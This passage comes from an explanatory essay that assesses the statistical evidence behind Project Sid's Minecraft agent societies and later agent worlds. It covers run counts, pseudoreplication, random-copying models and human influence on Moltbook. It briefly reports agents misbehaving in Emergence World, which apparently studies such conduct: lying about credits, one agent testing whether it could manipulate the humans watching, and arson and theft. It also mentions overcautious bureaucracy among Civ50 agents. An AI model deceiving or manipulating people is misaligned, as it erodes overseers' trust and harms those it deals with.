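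Altera did not measure selection either. Twenty agents had instructions to promote Pastafarianism, and none had instructions to promote meditation. If Pastafarianism spread further, this could have been because it had more promoters. A fairer comparison would have given the same number of agents equally strong instructions to promote another doctrine.

A later experiment shows how selection can be measured. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had groups of 20 agents answer arithmetic problems for payment. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using a reworded copy of a successful agent's instructions. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent over 25 rounds. In a market that charged agents for each word or part of a word they produced, accuracy fell to 10 percent.

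Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version that replaced and copied agents at random, regardless of success. Average accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 percent. With ten runs, this rise was not statistically significant, but the rewording itself may have tended to produce more careful agents. Without this version, a reader might have attributed all of the first market's improvement to selection. Sid had no such comparison and only one run, while Pilgrim and colleagues ran each version ten times.

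Cumulative cultural evolution is more demanding still. Mesoudi and Thornton set out four minimum requirements: an individual has to change a behavior, others have to learn the change from that individual, the change has to improve performance, and the process has to repeat so that improvements build on one another. They exclude cases in which a single new behavior spreads and then stays the same. Meerkat pups, for example, can learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs that researchers provide, but they do not improve the technique.

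Homing pigeons have met the standard. In an experiment that Mesoudi and Thornton describe, one pigeon learned a route home and then flew it with an inexperienced partner. Researchers then kept replacing the more experienced bird with a new one for five generations. The final routes were shorter than those of single birds or unchanging pairs that had made the same journey repeatedly.

Altera did not claim that its agents had done anything like this, and the religion looks more like the meerkats' eggs, since in both cases researchers introduced something new and others picked it up. To match the pigeons' shorter route, villagers would have had to improve on the priests' version, perhaps by organizing dinners that fed more people, and later villagers would have had to improve on that.

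Two and a half hours with the same 500 agents may not have given cumulative culture much chance to develop. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes an artificial world built for it, where agents leave behind lasting objects and new generations replace old ones, so researchers can trace how one object descends from another. *GlossoGen* (2026) found that agents could develop new languages and pass some of them on to newcomers, including newcomers unable to invent such a language themselves. Language-model agents may therefore be capable of more than Altera could record in 2024.

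Altera's measures of religion cover only what the converts said. Altera designed its agents so that their speech would fit their intentions, but farming doesn't conflict with the faith, so a villager could talk about the Flying Spaghetti Monster and still farm exactly as before. A convert with a changed disposition might have given food to strangers because the church valued hospitality, or kept holding dinners in a town with no priests. Nona's traits include avoiding work, so if she had started getting up early to cook for the congregation, the religion would have led her to act against her instructions.

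## How much chance alone could produce

The town fashions and the spread of Pastafarianism both come from one run of 500 agents. For most of the smaller experiments, *Project Sid* reports between three and six runs per condition. The table lists all the experiments and what the error bars on Altera's charts were calculated across. An error bar marks a range around an average, and it reflects variation among agents when calculated within one village, but variation between villages when calculated across several.

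| Experiment | Agents | Length | Runs per condition | Error bars taken over | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering items alone | 25 | 30 minutes | 5 | Not described | No action awareness; baseline agents |
| Gathering items for longer | 49 | 4 hours | 1 shown | None | Other language models |
| Lila's change of mood | 1, plus 3 characters | Not given | 4 | 4 runs | No social awareness |
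| The chef | 1, plus 4 characters | Not given | 6 | 6 runs | None |
| Friendships | 50 | Over 4 hours | Unclear | Agents | No social modules |
| Jobs | 30 | 20 minutes | 3 | 3 runs | No social awareness; other community goals |
| Taxes, two example runs | 29 | 20 minutes | 1 | 25 constituents | Opposite influencers |
| Taxes, all runs | 29 | 20 minutes | 4 | 4 runs | Frozen law; reduced agents |
| Themes | 500 | 2.5 hours | 1 | Not described | Countryside |
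| Religion | 500 | 2.5 hours | 1 (the same run) | None | None |
| Thousand-agent societies | Over 1,000 | Not given | Not analyzed | None | None |

### Why two runs differ

Some of the randomness in a run comes from the language model. A higher temperature setting makes the model pick less likely words more often, and a different word early on can lead to a different conversation. PIANO's modules also run at different speeds, so a slow reply from the model could change what an agent has heard before its next decision.

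The starting conditions of the 500-agent run also depended on chance. A language model generated the agents' personalities, and Altera randomized their starting positions and inventories. The maps in the friendship experiment were random too.

Yang told Mitchell that reruns of the large simulations were "pretty different", and that the team ran a standard benchmark simulation every day while it was working on Sid. Comparing those daily runs might have shown how much chance mattered, including how often a fashion or a religion took hold, but *Project Sid* does not compare them.

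The near-exact replays that Yang described require an open model with its temperature set to zero and a fixed random seed (the number from which a computer generates its "random" choices). GPT-4o is closed, so Altera did not have this degree of control.

Exact replay lets researchers change one detail of a run and see what follows, but it can't measure chance because an unchanged run produces the same history every time. To measure chance, researchers have to vary the random seed. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) did this with a simulated technology forum, running it 30 times with the same settings and a different seed each time. For Sid's towns, researchers would also need to vary the starting villagers and their locations to learn how much the results depended on who happened to live where.

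### One village is one observation

Suppose an ecologist wants to know whether maple leaves rot at different rates in shallow and deep water. She sinks eight bags of leaves at one spot a meter down and eight at another spot ten meters down. If the two sets rot at different rates, the spots differ, but depth may not be the reason, because two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much.

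*Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984) uses this example to explain pseudoreplication, the mistake of treating observations as independent repeats of an experiment when they are not. Hurlbert found this mistake in 48 percent of the ecological studies he checked that used statistical tests.

Altera's charts of two example tax runs each show a 95 percent interval calculated across 25 constituents, who all lived under one law and could hear the same three influencers. If the constituents are treated as independent, the interval shows how precisely the average payment in that village is known, but not how a second village would have behaved.

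A standard formula estimates how many independent observations a group is worth:

effective number = m / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

Here m is the number of agents in a run, and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how much more alike agents in the same run are than agents in different runs. With 25 agents and an ICC of 0.2, the effective number is 25 / 5.8, or about 4.3. With 500 agents it is about 5.0, and it can never exceed 1 / 0.2, or 5. A second run would therefore add more information than adding 475 agents to the first.

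The value of 0.2 is only an illustration. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most such correlations fall between 0 and 0.20. The correlation among tax payments after Sid's vote could easily have been higher, since every constituent in a run received the same new law. At 0.8, the 25 constituents would provide about as much information as 1.2 independent observations.

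*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) measured the correlation among language-model agents. Each group had eight agents from the same model, and each agent received a private briefing about how to divide a budget. Some groups then talked for 30 rounds, while others did not talk. Before and after, every agent answered a short personality questionnaire unrelated to budgets.

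Agents that had talked shifted their answers more than those that had not. In one of the two budget problems, all eight groups that talked had a larger average shift than any of the five that did not. The correlation between agents in the same group ranged from slightly below zero to 0.129. With a correlation of 0.129, a group of 25 agents would provide only about as much statistical information as six independent agents.

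This looks a little like the carry-over that a changed disposition requires, because the questionnaire was unrelated to the discussion. But the extra shift was small, about 0.18 points per personality trait, and agents that wrote alone for the same number of turns showed about three-quarters of it. The difference between talking and writing alone was not statistically significant, so much of the shift may come from having a longer history in the prompt.

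Schank contends in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?* that Hurlbert's argument rests on misunderstandings of statistical independence and of how hypothesis tests work. Hurlbert later pointed out that some experiments without repeated treatments can still be tested validly. The low correlations in some of Zheng and colleagues' groups also suggest that agents in one world can sometimes be nearly independent. However, researchers need several runs to measure the correlation, so Altera could not have shown from its single 500-agent run that the correlation was low there.

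### What three or four runs can show

The usual 95 percent interval for an average is

average ± t × SD / √n

where n is the number of runs, SD is the standard deviation (a measure of how much results typically vary from run to run), and t is a multiplier that grows as n shrinks. With four runs, t is 3.18 and √n is 2, so the interval extends 1.6 standard deviations either side of the average. With three it extends 2.5. With one run there is no variation between runs to measure, so there is no interval at all.

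The table also gives the smallest true difference between two conditions that a standard test would detect 80 percent of the time (80 percent power, a common target). These figures assume that results across runs follow a bell curve.

| Runs per condition | 95% interval, in SDs either side | Difference detected 80% of the time, in SDs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cannot be calculated | Cannot be calculated |
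| 3 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 17 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Altera would have needed about 17 runs per condition to reliably detect a difference of one standard deviation, which is large by the standards of most social science. *Using the Student's t-test with extremely small sample sizes* simulated tests with only two to five observations per group and found that they could still reliably detect very large effects, while the rate of false alarms mostly stayed close to the intended 5 percent.

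The tax result is probably one of these. In the anti-tax run with published figures, average payments fell from 20 to 9 percent of the agents' belongings. Suppose payments normally vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the other anti-tax runs fell by a similar amount and payments in the pro-tax runs held steady, the gap would be 11 points, or 5.5 standard deviations, and four runs per condition would be more than enough to distinguish it from chance.

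A simpler calculation, without the standard deviation, is to count the ways to divide eight runs into two groups of four. There are 70, and only one puts the four highest payments in the pro-tax group. If the influencers made no difference, a perfect split in that direction would happen 1.4 percent of the time. *Project Sid* does not list the eight results, so readers cannot check whether the split was perfect, but the average payments did move in opposite directions.

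Four runs are much weaker evidence that an effect is absent than that one is present. When Altera froze the law, payments stayed about the same under both kinds of influencer. If the campaigns had caused a gap of 2 percentage points, with the same standard deviation as before, four runs per condition would have detected it only about a fifth of the time. The frozen-law runs rule out a large direct effect of the campaigns on payments, but constituents who heard Lira may still have paid slightly more than those who heard Thorin.

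The job experiment had only three runs per condition. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and in two of those, every result in one group is higher than every result in the other. Chance alone would therefore produce a perfect split, in one direction or the other, 10 percent of the time. A test based on such splits cannot give a probability below 10 percent, as Zheng and colleagues note about their own smaller comparisons. The t-test can, because it also depends on how far apart the results are.

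Altera had good reason to expect less variety without the social awareness module, so the direction of that result is believable, but its size is less certain. *May the Power Be With You* warns against assuming that a significant result from a small sample means the true effect is large, because estimates from noisy data are imprecise.

Some of Altera's error bars are also narrower than readers may assume. In the mood and chef experiments, they show the standard error (SD / √n), without the multiplier t. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* points out that with three observations, such a bar is only a 58 percent interval. By the same calculation, the bars are about 61 percent intervals for the four mood runs and 64 percent intervals for the six chef runs. The chef bars would have to be about two and a half times as long to be 95 percent intervals.

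According to *When is Enough Enough?* (2026), even a slight difference becomes statistically significant with enough runs, so researchers would still have to judge whether a difference is large enough to matter. A thousand runs might show that anti-tax influencers lower payments under a frozen law by a hundredth of a percentage point, which is too small to call a change of disposition.

### How a town could get its ecologists by luck

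There was only one 500-agent run, so we can't calculate how much the towns' fashions vary between runs, but we can estimate how uneven the towns could have been before any villagers spoke.

Suppose that 5 percent of the personalities Altera generated were keen on ecology. A town of 33 would have 1.65 such agents on average, but the actual number would vary:

| Keen ecologists in a town of 33 | Probability |
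|---|---|
| None | 0.18 |
| One | 0.32 |
| Two | 0.27 |
| Three | 0.15 |
| Four or more | 0.08 |

Eight percent is a small chance for any particular town, but there were six towns. The probability that at least one of them has four or more ecologists is

1 − 0.92⁶ ≈ 0.40

There is also about a 70 percent chance that at least one town has none. Someone comparing the two towns might conclude that they had developed different values, when the software had assigned them different villagers by chance.

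In Sid the chance would have been slightly lower, because 20 of Meadowbrook's 33 inhabitants were priests. Counting only the other 13 reduces it from 40 to about 35 percent.

However, other themes could have stood out instead of ecology. Altera picked out the popular themes after the run, and had not predicted that Woodhaven would care about ecology or that Clearwater would like pranks. Its list has ten themes, leaving out the church, the pasta gatherings and the oak-log error. If 5 percent of agents were natural enthusiasts for each theme, independently of the others, the chance that at least one town would have four or more enthusiasts for the same theme would be over 99 percent.

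If a town happened to start with four enthusiasts and they won over their neighbors, a real local custom could develop. It would have spread socially, but the town would have ended up with that custom by chance.

Altera could have checked this without rerunning the simulation, by counting the ecologists and jokers in the trait text of each town's original inhabitants. If Woodhaven had started with no more ecologists than the other towns, the explanation would have to be something else, perhaps the forest or what the villagers told one another.

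### Fashions that nobody prefers

Even towns with identical villagers could come to differ by chance. *Random drift and culture change* (Bentley, Hahn and Shennan, 2004) describes a simple model of how this happens. At each step, every individual either copies the choice of someone picked at random from the step before or, with a small probability μ, invents something new. No choice is better than any other, and no individual prefers one choice over another.

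Some choices still become popular, because one that happens to gain a few followers is more likely to be copied at the next step. Most inventions disappear, a few become very common, and nobody can predict which. Bentley and colleagues found that the model reproduced the mix of common and rare variants among American first names, patent citations and decorations on Neolithic pottery from a German valley.

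Random copying can serve as a null model, which calculates what the data would look like if no variant had an advantage. Researchers can then look for fashions that the model cannot explain. Herzog, Bentley and Hahn (2004), in *Random drift and large shifts in popularity of dog breeds*, found that random copying accounted for most of the changes in which dogs Americans bought over 50 years. The popularity of a few breeds changed much more than the model allows, and those changes need a special explanation.

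Chance has more effect in small groups. If a fifth of a population favors pranks, the share after one round of random copying will typically differ by

√(0.2 × 0.8 / N)

where N is the number of individuals. For a town of 33 this is about 7 percentage points, and for a population of 500 it is just under 2. Several rounds of copying could therefore make pranks very popular in a small town, or wipe them out, without anyone having come to like them more or less.

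The model also predicts that, given enough time, two randomly chosen members of a group will make the same choice with probability 1 / (1 + 2Nμ). With one invention per hundred choices, that is 60 percent in an isolated town of 33 but only 9 percent in a single population of 500. Separate towns would therefore tend to have their own dominant fashions even if everyone copied at random. Sid's towns were not isolated, and two and a half hours may have been too short to reach these figures, but the tendency would be the same.

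Real AI agents can behave much like this model. In May and June 2026, agents taking a timed test that OpenAI ran found they could edit a small public wiki and used it to leave each other notes. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) compared what each agent wrote with what it could have seen beforehand.

The agents made up usernames from pieces such as "Agent", "Helper" and "Scout". If two in ten recent names contained "Scout", about two in ten newcomers used it too. "Watcher" was common one day and "Scout" a few days later, apparently only because somebody had used them first. In De Marzo and colleagues' version of the random-copying model, newcomers invented 7 percent of their name pieces and copied the rest from the last 30 names. The model predicted 252 different pieces, and the agents used 256.

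Wording followed a similar pattern. Agents mostly copied the style of the page they were writing on, so each page became fairly consistent but differed from the others, rather like Sid's towns. Each agent lasted only about an hour and remembered nothing afterward. The group therefore had fashions and local customs even though no agent carried a lasting change from one test to another.

Other processes can produce similar patterns, so a good fit does not prove that copying was random. The wiki agents also had a practical reason to write so that others would understand. Language models often favor some answers from the start, which the simplest model of random copying leaves out.

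Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, studied the effects of such a bias and of chance using GPT-4o, the model behind most of Sid. Pairs of agents repeatedly named the same object, choosing between "Dog" and "Cat". Each listener kept a record of what it had heard, so one agent's arbitrary choice could influence the next agent's. In groups of eight, the winning name varied from run to run. In groups of 800, "Cat" won consistently because the model's slight preference for that name outweighed the chance variation in individual choices.

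Simulating more agents may therefore make a result more repeatable without making it depend any more on the agents' experience. If a thousand GPT-4o agents took up gardening in every run, the most likely reason would be that GPT-4o tends to suggest gardening.

Repeating the 500-agent run with new villagers would help separate these explanations. If Woodhaven became the ecology town nearly every time, its name and its forest would be the obvious causes. If its villagers' main interest changed between runs, from ecology to dancing to pranks, the original interest in ecology was probably an accident of who lived there or who spoke first.

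## Runs without controls: the thousand-agent stories and later agent worlds

The stories that made Project Sid famous come from its large runs. In one story, villagers placed torches to guide lost neighbors home. In another, a priest traded more than anyone else because he was bribing people to convert. Agents also adopted gems as money, and two societies passed different laws under leaders resembling Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. Altera told these stories in a September 2024 video and in interviews, but none of them is among the experiments in the paper, *Project Sid*.

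### Torches, bribes and two constitutions

Yang told the torch story to Mitchell. Shuying Luo, Altera's technology chief, used to join the company's daily benchmark simulation as a player to check that it was running properly. One day she found torches all over the ground, and the team spent a long time working out why. Some villagers could not find others they were looking for, so they told the mayor. The mayor told his son, who had recently converted to Pastafarianism, that he would organize a search party. The priest was holding a religious event at the time. The son combined the search party and the event into a "pasta party" where everyone would plant torches as a beacon, and he persuaded other villagers to join.

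Right after saying "This was completely emergent," Yang explained that Altera had told one agent "you're the pasta priest and you should spread your religion" and had told the mayor to run the town.

The two statements are compatible. Nobody at Altera had thought of the torches, and the plan passed through several agents before one carried it out. But the prompts supplied much of the motivation. A mayor told to run a town has a reason to look for missing residents, and a priest told to spread a religion has a reason to hold events. Minecraft players also commonly mark routes with torches, so GPT-4o did not have to invent the method.

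The most interesting character is the mayor's son, who in Yang's account picked up the religion from others and then used it for a purpose the priest had not suggested. This is close to applying a new belief to a new situation. However, he had only just converted and the priest's event was still going on, so the story cannot show whether the change would have lasted.

The story of the bribing priest comes from Altera's video, which, according to Slashdot, presents him as the most active trader in the simulation because he paid townsfolk to convert. Altera had given him the goal of spreading the religion, so the bribes show that an agent could find its own way to pursue an assigned goal. They do not show that he had become greedy or corrupt, though some headlines suggested it. The video's narrator also says these worlds are "always different", so the priest may have been the top trader in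 only one of them.

*Entirely AI populated civilization develops priest-led cults in Minecraft*, from CryptoSlate, reported a market economy with gems as its currency, and BBC Science Focus' *1,000 AIs were left to build their own village* later identified the gems as emeralds. Computer-controlled villagers in the ordinary game already trade in emeralds. GPT-4o's training data probably described this many times, so the agents may simply have adopted Minecraft's existing money instead of settling on a currency themselves.

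For the political story, Altera gave two societies the same constitution in a shared Google document, which agents could vote to amend. CryptoSlate quotes Yang as saying the society under the Trump figure passed laws to increase police numbers, while the one under the Harris figure turned to criminal justice reform and abolished the death penalty. Yang called this the first time agents could "form a democracy and govern themselves", although Altera had provided the constitution and the means of changing it.

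The two societies at least allow a comparison, since they had the same constitution but different leaders. But their laws match what the real politicians are known for, and GPT-4o's training data covers both politicians at length. As with the job titles in the military and artistic villages, the model might have produced the same laws without any simulation.

In a less famous story, reported by CryptoSlate, a farmer called Olivia sacrificed her ambitions for the good of the village. BBC Science Focus describes other agents persuading a restless farmer to keep feeding the group instead of going on adventures. If this is the same farmer, the second version is more useful here, because it describes social pressure overriding a preference. But we can't tell from it whether she still wanted to farm after her neighbors stopped asking.

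### What a good story is evidence of

One well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen. If the torch story is accurate, agents running on GPT-4o could pass on a piece of news, combine two plans and organize a group to carry out the result.

A single case cannot show how often such things happen, especially if people were looking out for surprises. Suppose there are 50 kinds of event that would make a good story, and each has a one in a thousand chance of occurring in any given run. The chance of seeing at least one of them in 60 daily runs is

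1 − 0.999^(50 × 60) ≈ 0.95

After two months, Altera's staff would almost certainly have had something remarkable to report, even though any particular story might never happen again. They would also have had about 57 days without such an event, which would not have been shown in videos.

A story also does not establish causes. The team traced the torches back through a chain of conversations, but one could find such a chain behind anything that happens in a village. To find out whether the son's conversion mattered, Altera would have had to restart the run from just before it, leave the conversion out, and see how often torches still appeared. In Altera's experience, small events could have large effects. In one scenario, a queen gave tasks to managers, who passed them on to workers, and one agent's communication failure could send the whole group further and further from its goal.

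Altera also helped the agents more than the stories suggest. Yang told BBC Science Focus that groups of agents sometimes fell into endless polite agreement or chased goals they could not reach. Altera then had to "introduce things into the society" to stop it from collapsing. A lively village in a video may therefore be partly the result of fixes Altera made after duller runs.

Mitchell takes a more generous view. When Yang wondered how anyone could measure the progress of an agent society, Mitchell replied that showing complicated social situations can emerge is "a benchmark in itself", whatever those situations are. This is reasonable as a test of software. It would rule out agents that can only agree politely, and Altera's best runs would pass.

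But the standard is hard to apply without deciding what counts as emergence, because a village whose designers wrote every motive could pass as easily as one whose agents acquired their own. The benchmark also cannot distinguish software that produces a torch party every day from software that has done so only once.

Outsiders could check some of this if they had the records, but in June 2025 the public repository for *Project Sid* held no log of the conversations that led to the torches and no list of the daily runs from which Altera picked its stories.

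### Later worlds

Other groups have since built agent worlds with newer models. Most gave their agents less direction or ran for longer than Sid did.

| World | Models | Agents | Length | Instructions | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini team in Minecraft | Gemini 4 Argon | 4 players and an observer | 27 hours | Defeat the dragon; share the work as you like | 1 |
| Civ50 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 50 | 3 hours | Build a thriving civilization | Not reported |
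| AI Village | Several companies' models | A small group | Months | A series of shared goals | 1, continuing |
| Moltbook | Chosen by each owner | About 185,000 active | Over 8 months | Written by each owner | 1 |
| Emergence World | Four models, separately and mixed | 10 per town | 15 days | Roles, needs and laws | "Several" per town, 1 shown |

The four Gemini agents received the least instruction about their roles. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* prints most of the single paragraph they received about the game. That paragraph gave them the goal, allowed any means within the rules, and stated that "the players decide how to share the work". All four agents were copies of the same general-purpose coding agent, which played by writing short programs.

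Ten minutes after the first program ran, an agent called janesick proposed in the chat how to divide the work. Another, auratian, answered with a different plan within a minute, and a third, gyldenia, replied "Copy that!" Soon gyldenia was looking for food and beds, janesick was making tools, auratian was preparing a portal, and the fourth agent, bulicame, had gone to mine diamonds.

Altera's job prompt banned one occupation and told agents to keep any unfinished goal. The Gemini agents divided the work without such instructions, so that kind of prompting is not necessary, at least for newer models. Their roles also changed with the task. gyldenia started out gathering food and many hours later destroyed six of the ten crystals that restored the dragon's health. This looks more like a team following a plan than four agents with lasting preferences for different kinds of work.

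The run also provides a better record of cultural transmission than Sid's counts of the word "pasta". Nineteen minutes in, gyldenia warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting command and explained how to avoid it. According to *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, code containing the fix appears in 655 programs, and all four agents used it. The researchers kept every program and message, so they could check which agent had the fix first and which ones picked it up afterward. This matters because copies of one model might find the same fix independently.

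Some of what the agents learned clearly came from experience. The dragon killed them 69 times, and between attempts they wrote rules for fighting it, such as never waiting on the platform where players arrive. The designers had given them a general instruction to record lessons in a shared memory, but the content of these rules came from the fight. Nobody put the agents into a new world with those notes to see whether they had become more cautious in general.

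This was the researchers' first launch, and they acknowledge that one run cannot show how reliably the setup succeeds. They add that the model already had extensive knowledge of Minecraft.

### Fifty cautious colonists

Civ50 was closer to Sid in scale. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes the test, which researchers at the startup investor Y Combinator and at Olam Labs ran in autumn 2026. The researchers gave 50 agents three hours to build a thriving civilization. Zombies killed many of the agents on the first night. Although death had little consequence for the agents, the colony abandoned many of its ambitious early projects. It survived, but became cautious and very bureaucratic. For example, four agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to use one piece of bone meal on one block of wheat.

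The colonists' caution may come from a general tendency of GPT-6.1 Sol to set up procedures when many copies of it work together. The researchers said the behavior resembled what they had seen from coding agents, which don't encounter zombies. If the colonists did learn to be careful from the zombies, this would be a better example of a changed disposition than most of what happened in Sid, because the agents would have carried a lesson from one night into the rest of their work.

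Minecraft has a peaceful setting that removes zombies, so running a second colony on that setting would help separate the two explanations. If its agents also appointed fertilizer operators, the zombies were probably not the cause. This is easier to test than anything in Sid's large runs because the researchers have published their software.

The same project put GPT agents against teams running on Claude Opus 5.5, and Tom's Hardware reports that the GPT teams won six of seven games of Mindustry, a combat and defense game. The researchers linked this to how the teams were organized, with the GPT agents acting like a hive and the Claude agents following one leader but deciding democratically. Two equally strong teams would finish 6–1 or 7–0 about one time in eight, so the comparison could use more games.

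### The people behind the agents

The AI Village, which the nonprofit Sage started in April 2025, took agents out of games. It gave agents from several AI companies their own computers, a group chat and shared goals such as raising money for charity. The Village has lasted far longer than any Sid run, but it is a single run. Sage also sets the goals and brings in newer models, and in the early months visitors could talk to the agents. Any of these could change the group's habits, as could the agents' own experience.

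Human influence is a much bigger problem on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Within days, its agents appeared to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, declared their hostility to humanity and begun discussing their own consciousness. Crustafarianism is comparable to Sid's Pastafarianism, except that outsiders could not tell who had started it.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate human prompting from the agents' own activity by looking at when they posted. OpenClaw, the software behind these agents, normally wakes them at regular intervals of four hours or more. A person telling an agent to post right away would break this rhythm. Li measured it with the coefficient of variation:

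CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

An agent that posts exactly every four hours has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of 0 for the time between its posts. Li treated values below 0.5 as autonomous and values above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts over two weeks, 15.3 percent counted as autonomous, 54.8 percent counted as human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

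These percentages depend heavily on how often agents post when they wake. If an agent wakes on schedule and posts with probability p each time, with no human involved, its CoV is √(1 − p). An agent that posts half the time has a CoV of 0.71, which Li's method would class as ambiguous. It would have to post on more than three-quarters of its wake-ups to count as autonomous.

An outage can push an agent's CoV above 1, which random posting alone cannot do. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours during the study. Suppose an agent posted every four hours, except for one 48-hour gap caused by the outage, with ten regular gaps before it and ten after. If the calculation included the long gap, the agent's CoV would be about 1.5, and it would count as human-influenced despite its perfectly regular schedule.

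Li uses the outage to check the method, because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterward. Agents with irregular timing made up 87.7 percent of those posting in the first six hours, which Li interprets as human-operated agents returning first. But Li also reports that the share of regular agents jumped from 9.2 to 47.9 percent in the days after the restart, and attributes this to regular agents resuming before human operators returned. The two explanations contradict each other, so the outage only weakly supports the classification.

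Evidence besides timing also counts against the viral stories. None of the six that Li traced began with a clearly regular agent, and the first Crustafarian post came from an irregular one. References to "my human" echoed the platform's instruction file, which suggested sharing "something you helped your human with today," though they sounded like a custom among the agents. Four accounts produced about a third of all the comments in the first part of the study, nearly all on one day. In a keyword count like Altera's, that day would have looked like a cultural event.

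Even an agent that posts without prompting may be expressing its owner's wishes. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that owners write files setting out an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. These files serve the same purpose as Sid's trait text, but thousands of people write them and keep them private.

*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,659 agents with their owners' Twitter posts on 43 measures of topics, values, emotion and style. Agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled other users, even when the agents had no public biography. Pairs that were alike in one respect also tended to be alike in others. The researchers think agents absorbed some of this resemblance from working with their owners, because few people would deliberately configure so many traits at once.

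If Luo and colleagues are right, some agents on Moltbook picked up tendencies in one setting and carried them into another, which Sid's published experiments do not demonstrate. But the missing biography is weak evidence that an owner configured nothing, because the instruction files are separate and hidden. An owner who writes those files in their own style could also unintentionally make the agent broadly resemble them. To rule out these explanations, Luo and colleagues would need agents that start with identical files and then work for different people.

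*Form Without Function* (2026) found a vocabulary overlap of only 1.9 percent between owners and agents, which appears to contradict Luo and colleagues' results. This figure is the number of words both used divided by the number that either used. If an owner used 300 different words, an agent used 500 and they had 15 in common, the overlap would be 15 / 785, or 1.9 percent. Two short samples of writing on different subjects can easily have an overlap this low. An agent whose owner is unusually angry or interested in trading may still be a little angrier or more interested in trading than most, which is the kind of resemblance Luo and colleagues measured.

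There is less sign that Moltbook's agents learned from one another. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* found that no agent kept a dominant influence for long and that no common points of reference became established. But *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analyzed over 4 million posts from the site's first eight months and found many of the statistical patterns of human communities, including in how activity is distributed and how discussions branch. Such patterns can evidently appear without much of the mutual influence that shapes human groups.

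### Five towns and four models

In the most informative of the later worlds, researchers deliberately varied the model. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns that the company Emergence AI ran for 15 days each. Every town had ten agents with the same ten roles, the same laws and the same tools. The agents needed credits to recharge their energy and died if it ran out. They could also propose laws, which needed 70 percent of the vote to pass.

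The crime counts below, which cover punches, thefts and arson, come from the company's own account, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*.

| Model in the town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about 4 days | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 352 |

Emergence AI ran each town several times and says the general pattern was the same each time, though it shows only one run per town. Since the instructions were identical, consistent differences between the towns must come from the models. This result is clearer than any of the stories from Sid, and it suggests that much of an agent society's apparent character is present in the model before the society begins.

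The counts are less certain, since Akkil and colleagues list 237 violations in the mixed town, not 352. Crime is also only one kind of misbehavior. When the researchers checked agents' statements against payment records, the peaceful Claude town had the most confirmed lies, with 18 cases of agents claiming to have no credits when they had some.

The prompts, which Akkil and colleagues print in full, did much to encourage conflict. The "conflict mediator" role begins, "You manufacture productive conflict," and goes on to recommend physical confrontations. The intelligence specialist's role includes taking what it can, and every agent learns that punching someone can raise its influence, although violence is a crime. The arson tool's description says to use it "only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Because of these prompts, the Claude agents' peacefulness is more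 impressive, but the Gemini agents' fires are poor evidence that agents turn to arson when left alone.

Emergence AI also makes a claim like "completely emergent". It reports that an agent called Mira began testing whether its posts on the town billboard could manipulate the humans watching, and says it had not explicitly programmed this. But Mira's role text includes the instruction to "run social experiments to understand and influence agent behavior". Manipulating others was therefore already part of its assigned role, although choosing humans as subjects was new. The company also describes a striking but single incident, like that of the torches, in which Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal and in its diary called this an act that preserved "coherence".

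In its boldest claim, Emergence AI writes that Claude agents, peaceful among themselves, took up intimidation and theft in the mixed town, and suggests that a safe agent can learn bad norms from its peers. Akkil and colleagues report that the two Claude agents in that town committed three violations in 8,168 actions, all of them by an agent called Kade. Another agent, Flora, had burned down Kade's home twice. Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice.

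Kade took 4,122 actions in the mixed town and 1,826 in the Claude town, where it committed no violations. If its rate had been the same in both places, the expected number in the Claude town would have been

1,826 × 3 / 4,122 ≈ 1.3

and the chance of seeing none would have been about 26 percent, treating each action as independent. The zero is therefore quite compatible with an agent that never changed. Kade may have been ready to retaliate from the beginning and met nobody in the Claude town who gave it a reason.

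Akkil and colleagues also see peer pressure working in the other direction. Grok agents committed violations in 4.6 percent of their actions among themselves but only 0.4 percent in the mixed town, which the researchers attribute to the town's law-abiding majority. Elsewhere, though, they praise the Claude agents for staying constructive among a majority that broke the rules, although two of the ten agents committed 91 percent of the violations. The Grok comparison also covers all ten roles in the all-Grok town but only three in the mixed town, and those three do not include the conflict mediator. Comparing the same three roles in both towns would be fairer.

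Emergence AI has released its prompts and logs, so outsiders can make that comparison, which they cannot do for Sid. The logs cannot show whether Flora's fires changed Kade permanently. Testing that would require moving Kade, with its memories, into the peaceful Claude town and seeing whether it started stealing from neighbors who had done it no harm.

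## Controlled experiments on simpler agent populations

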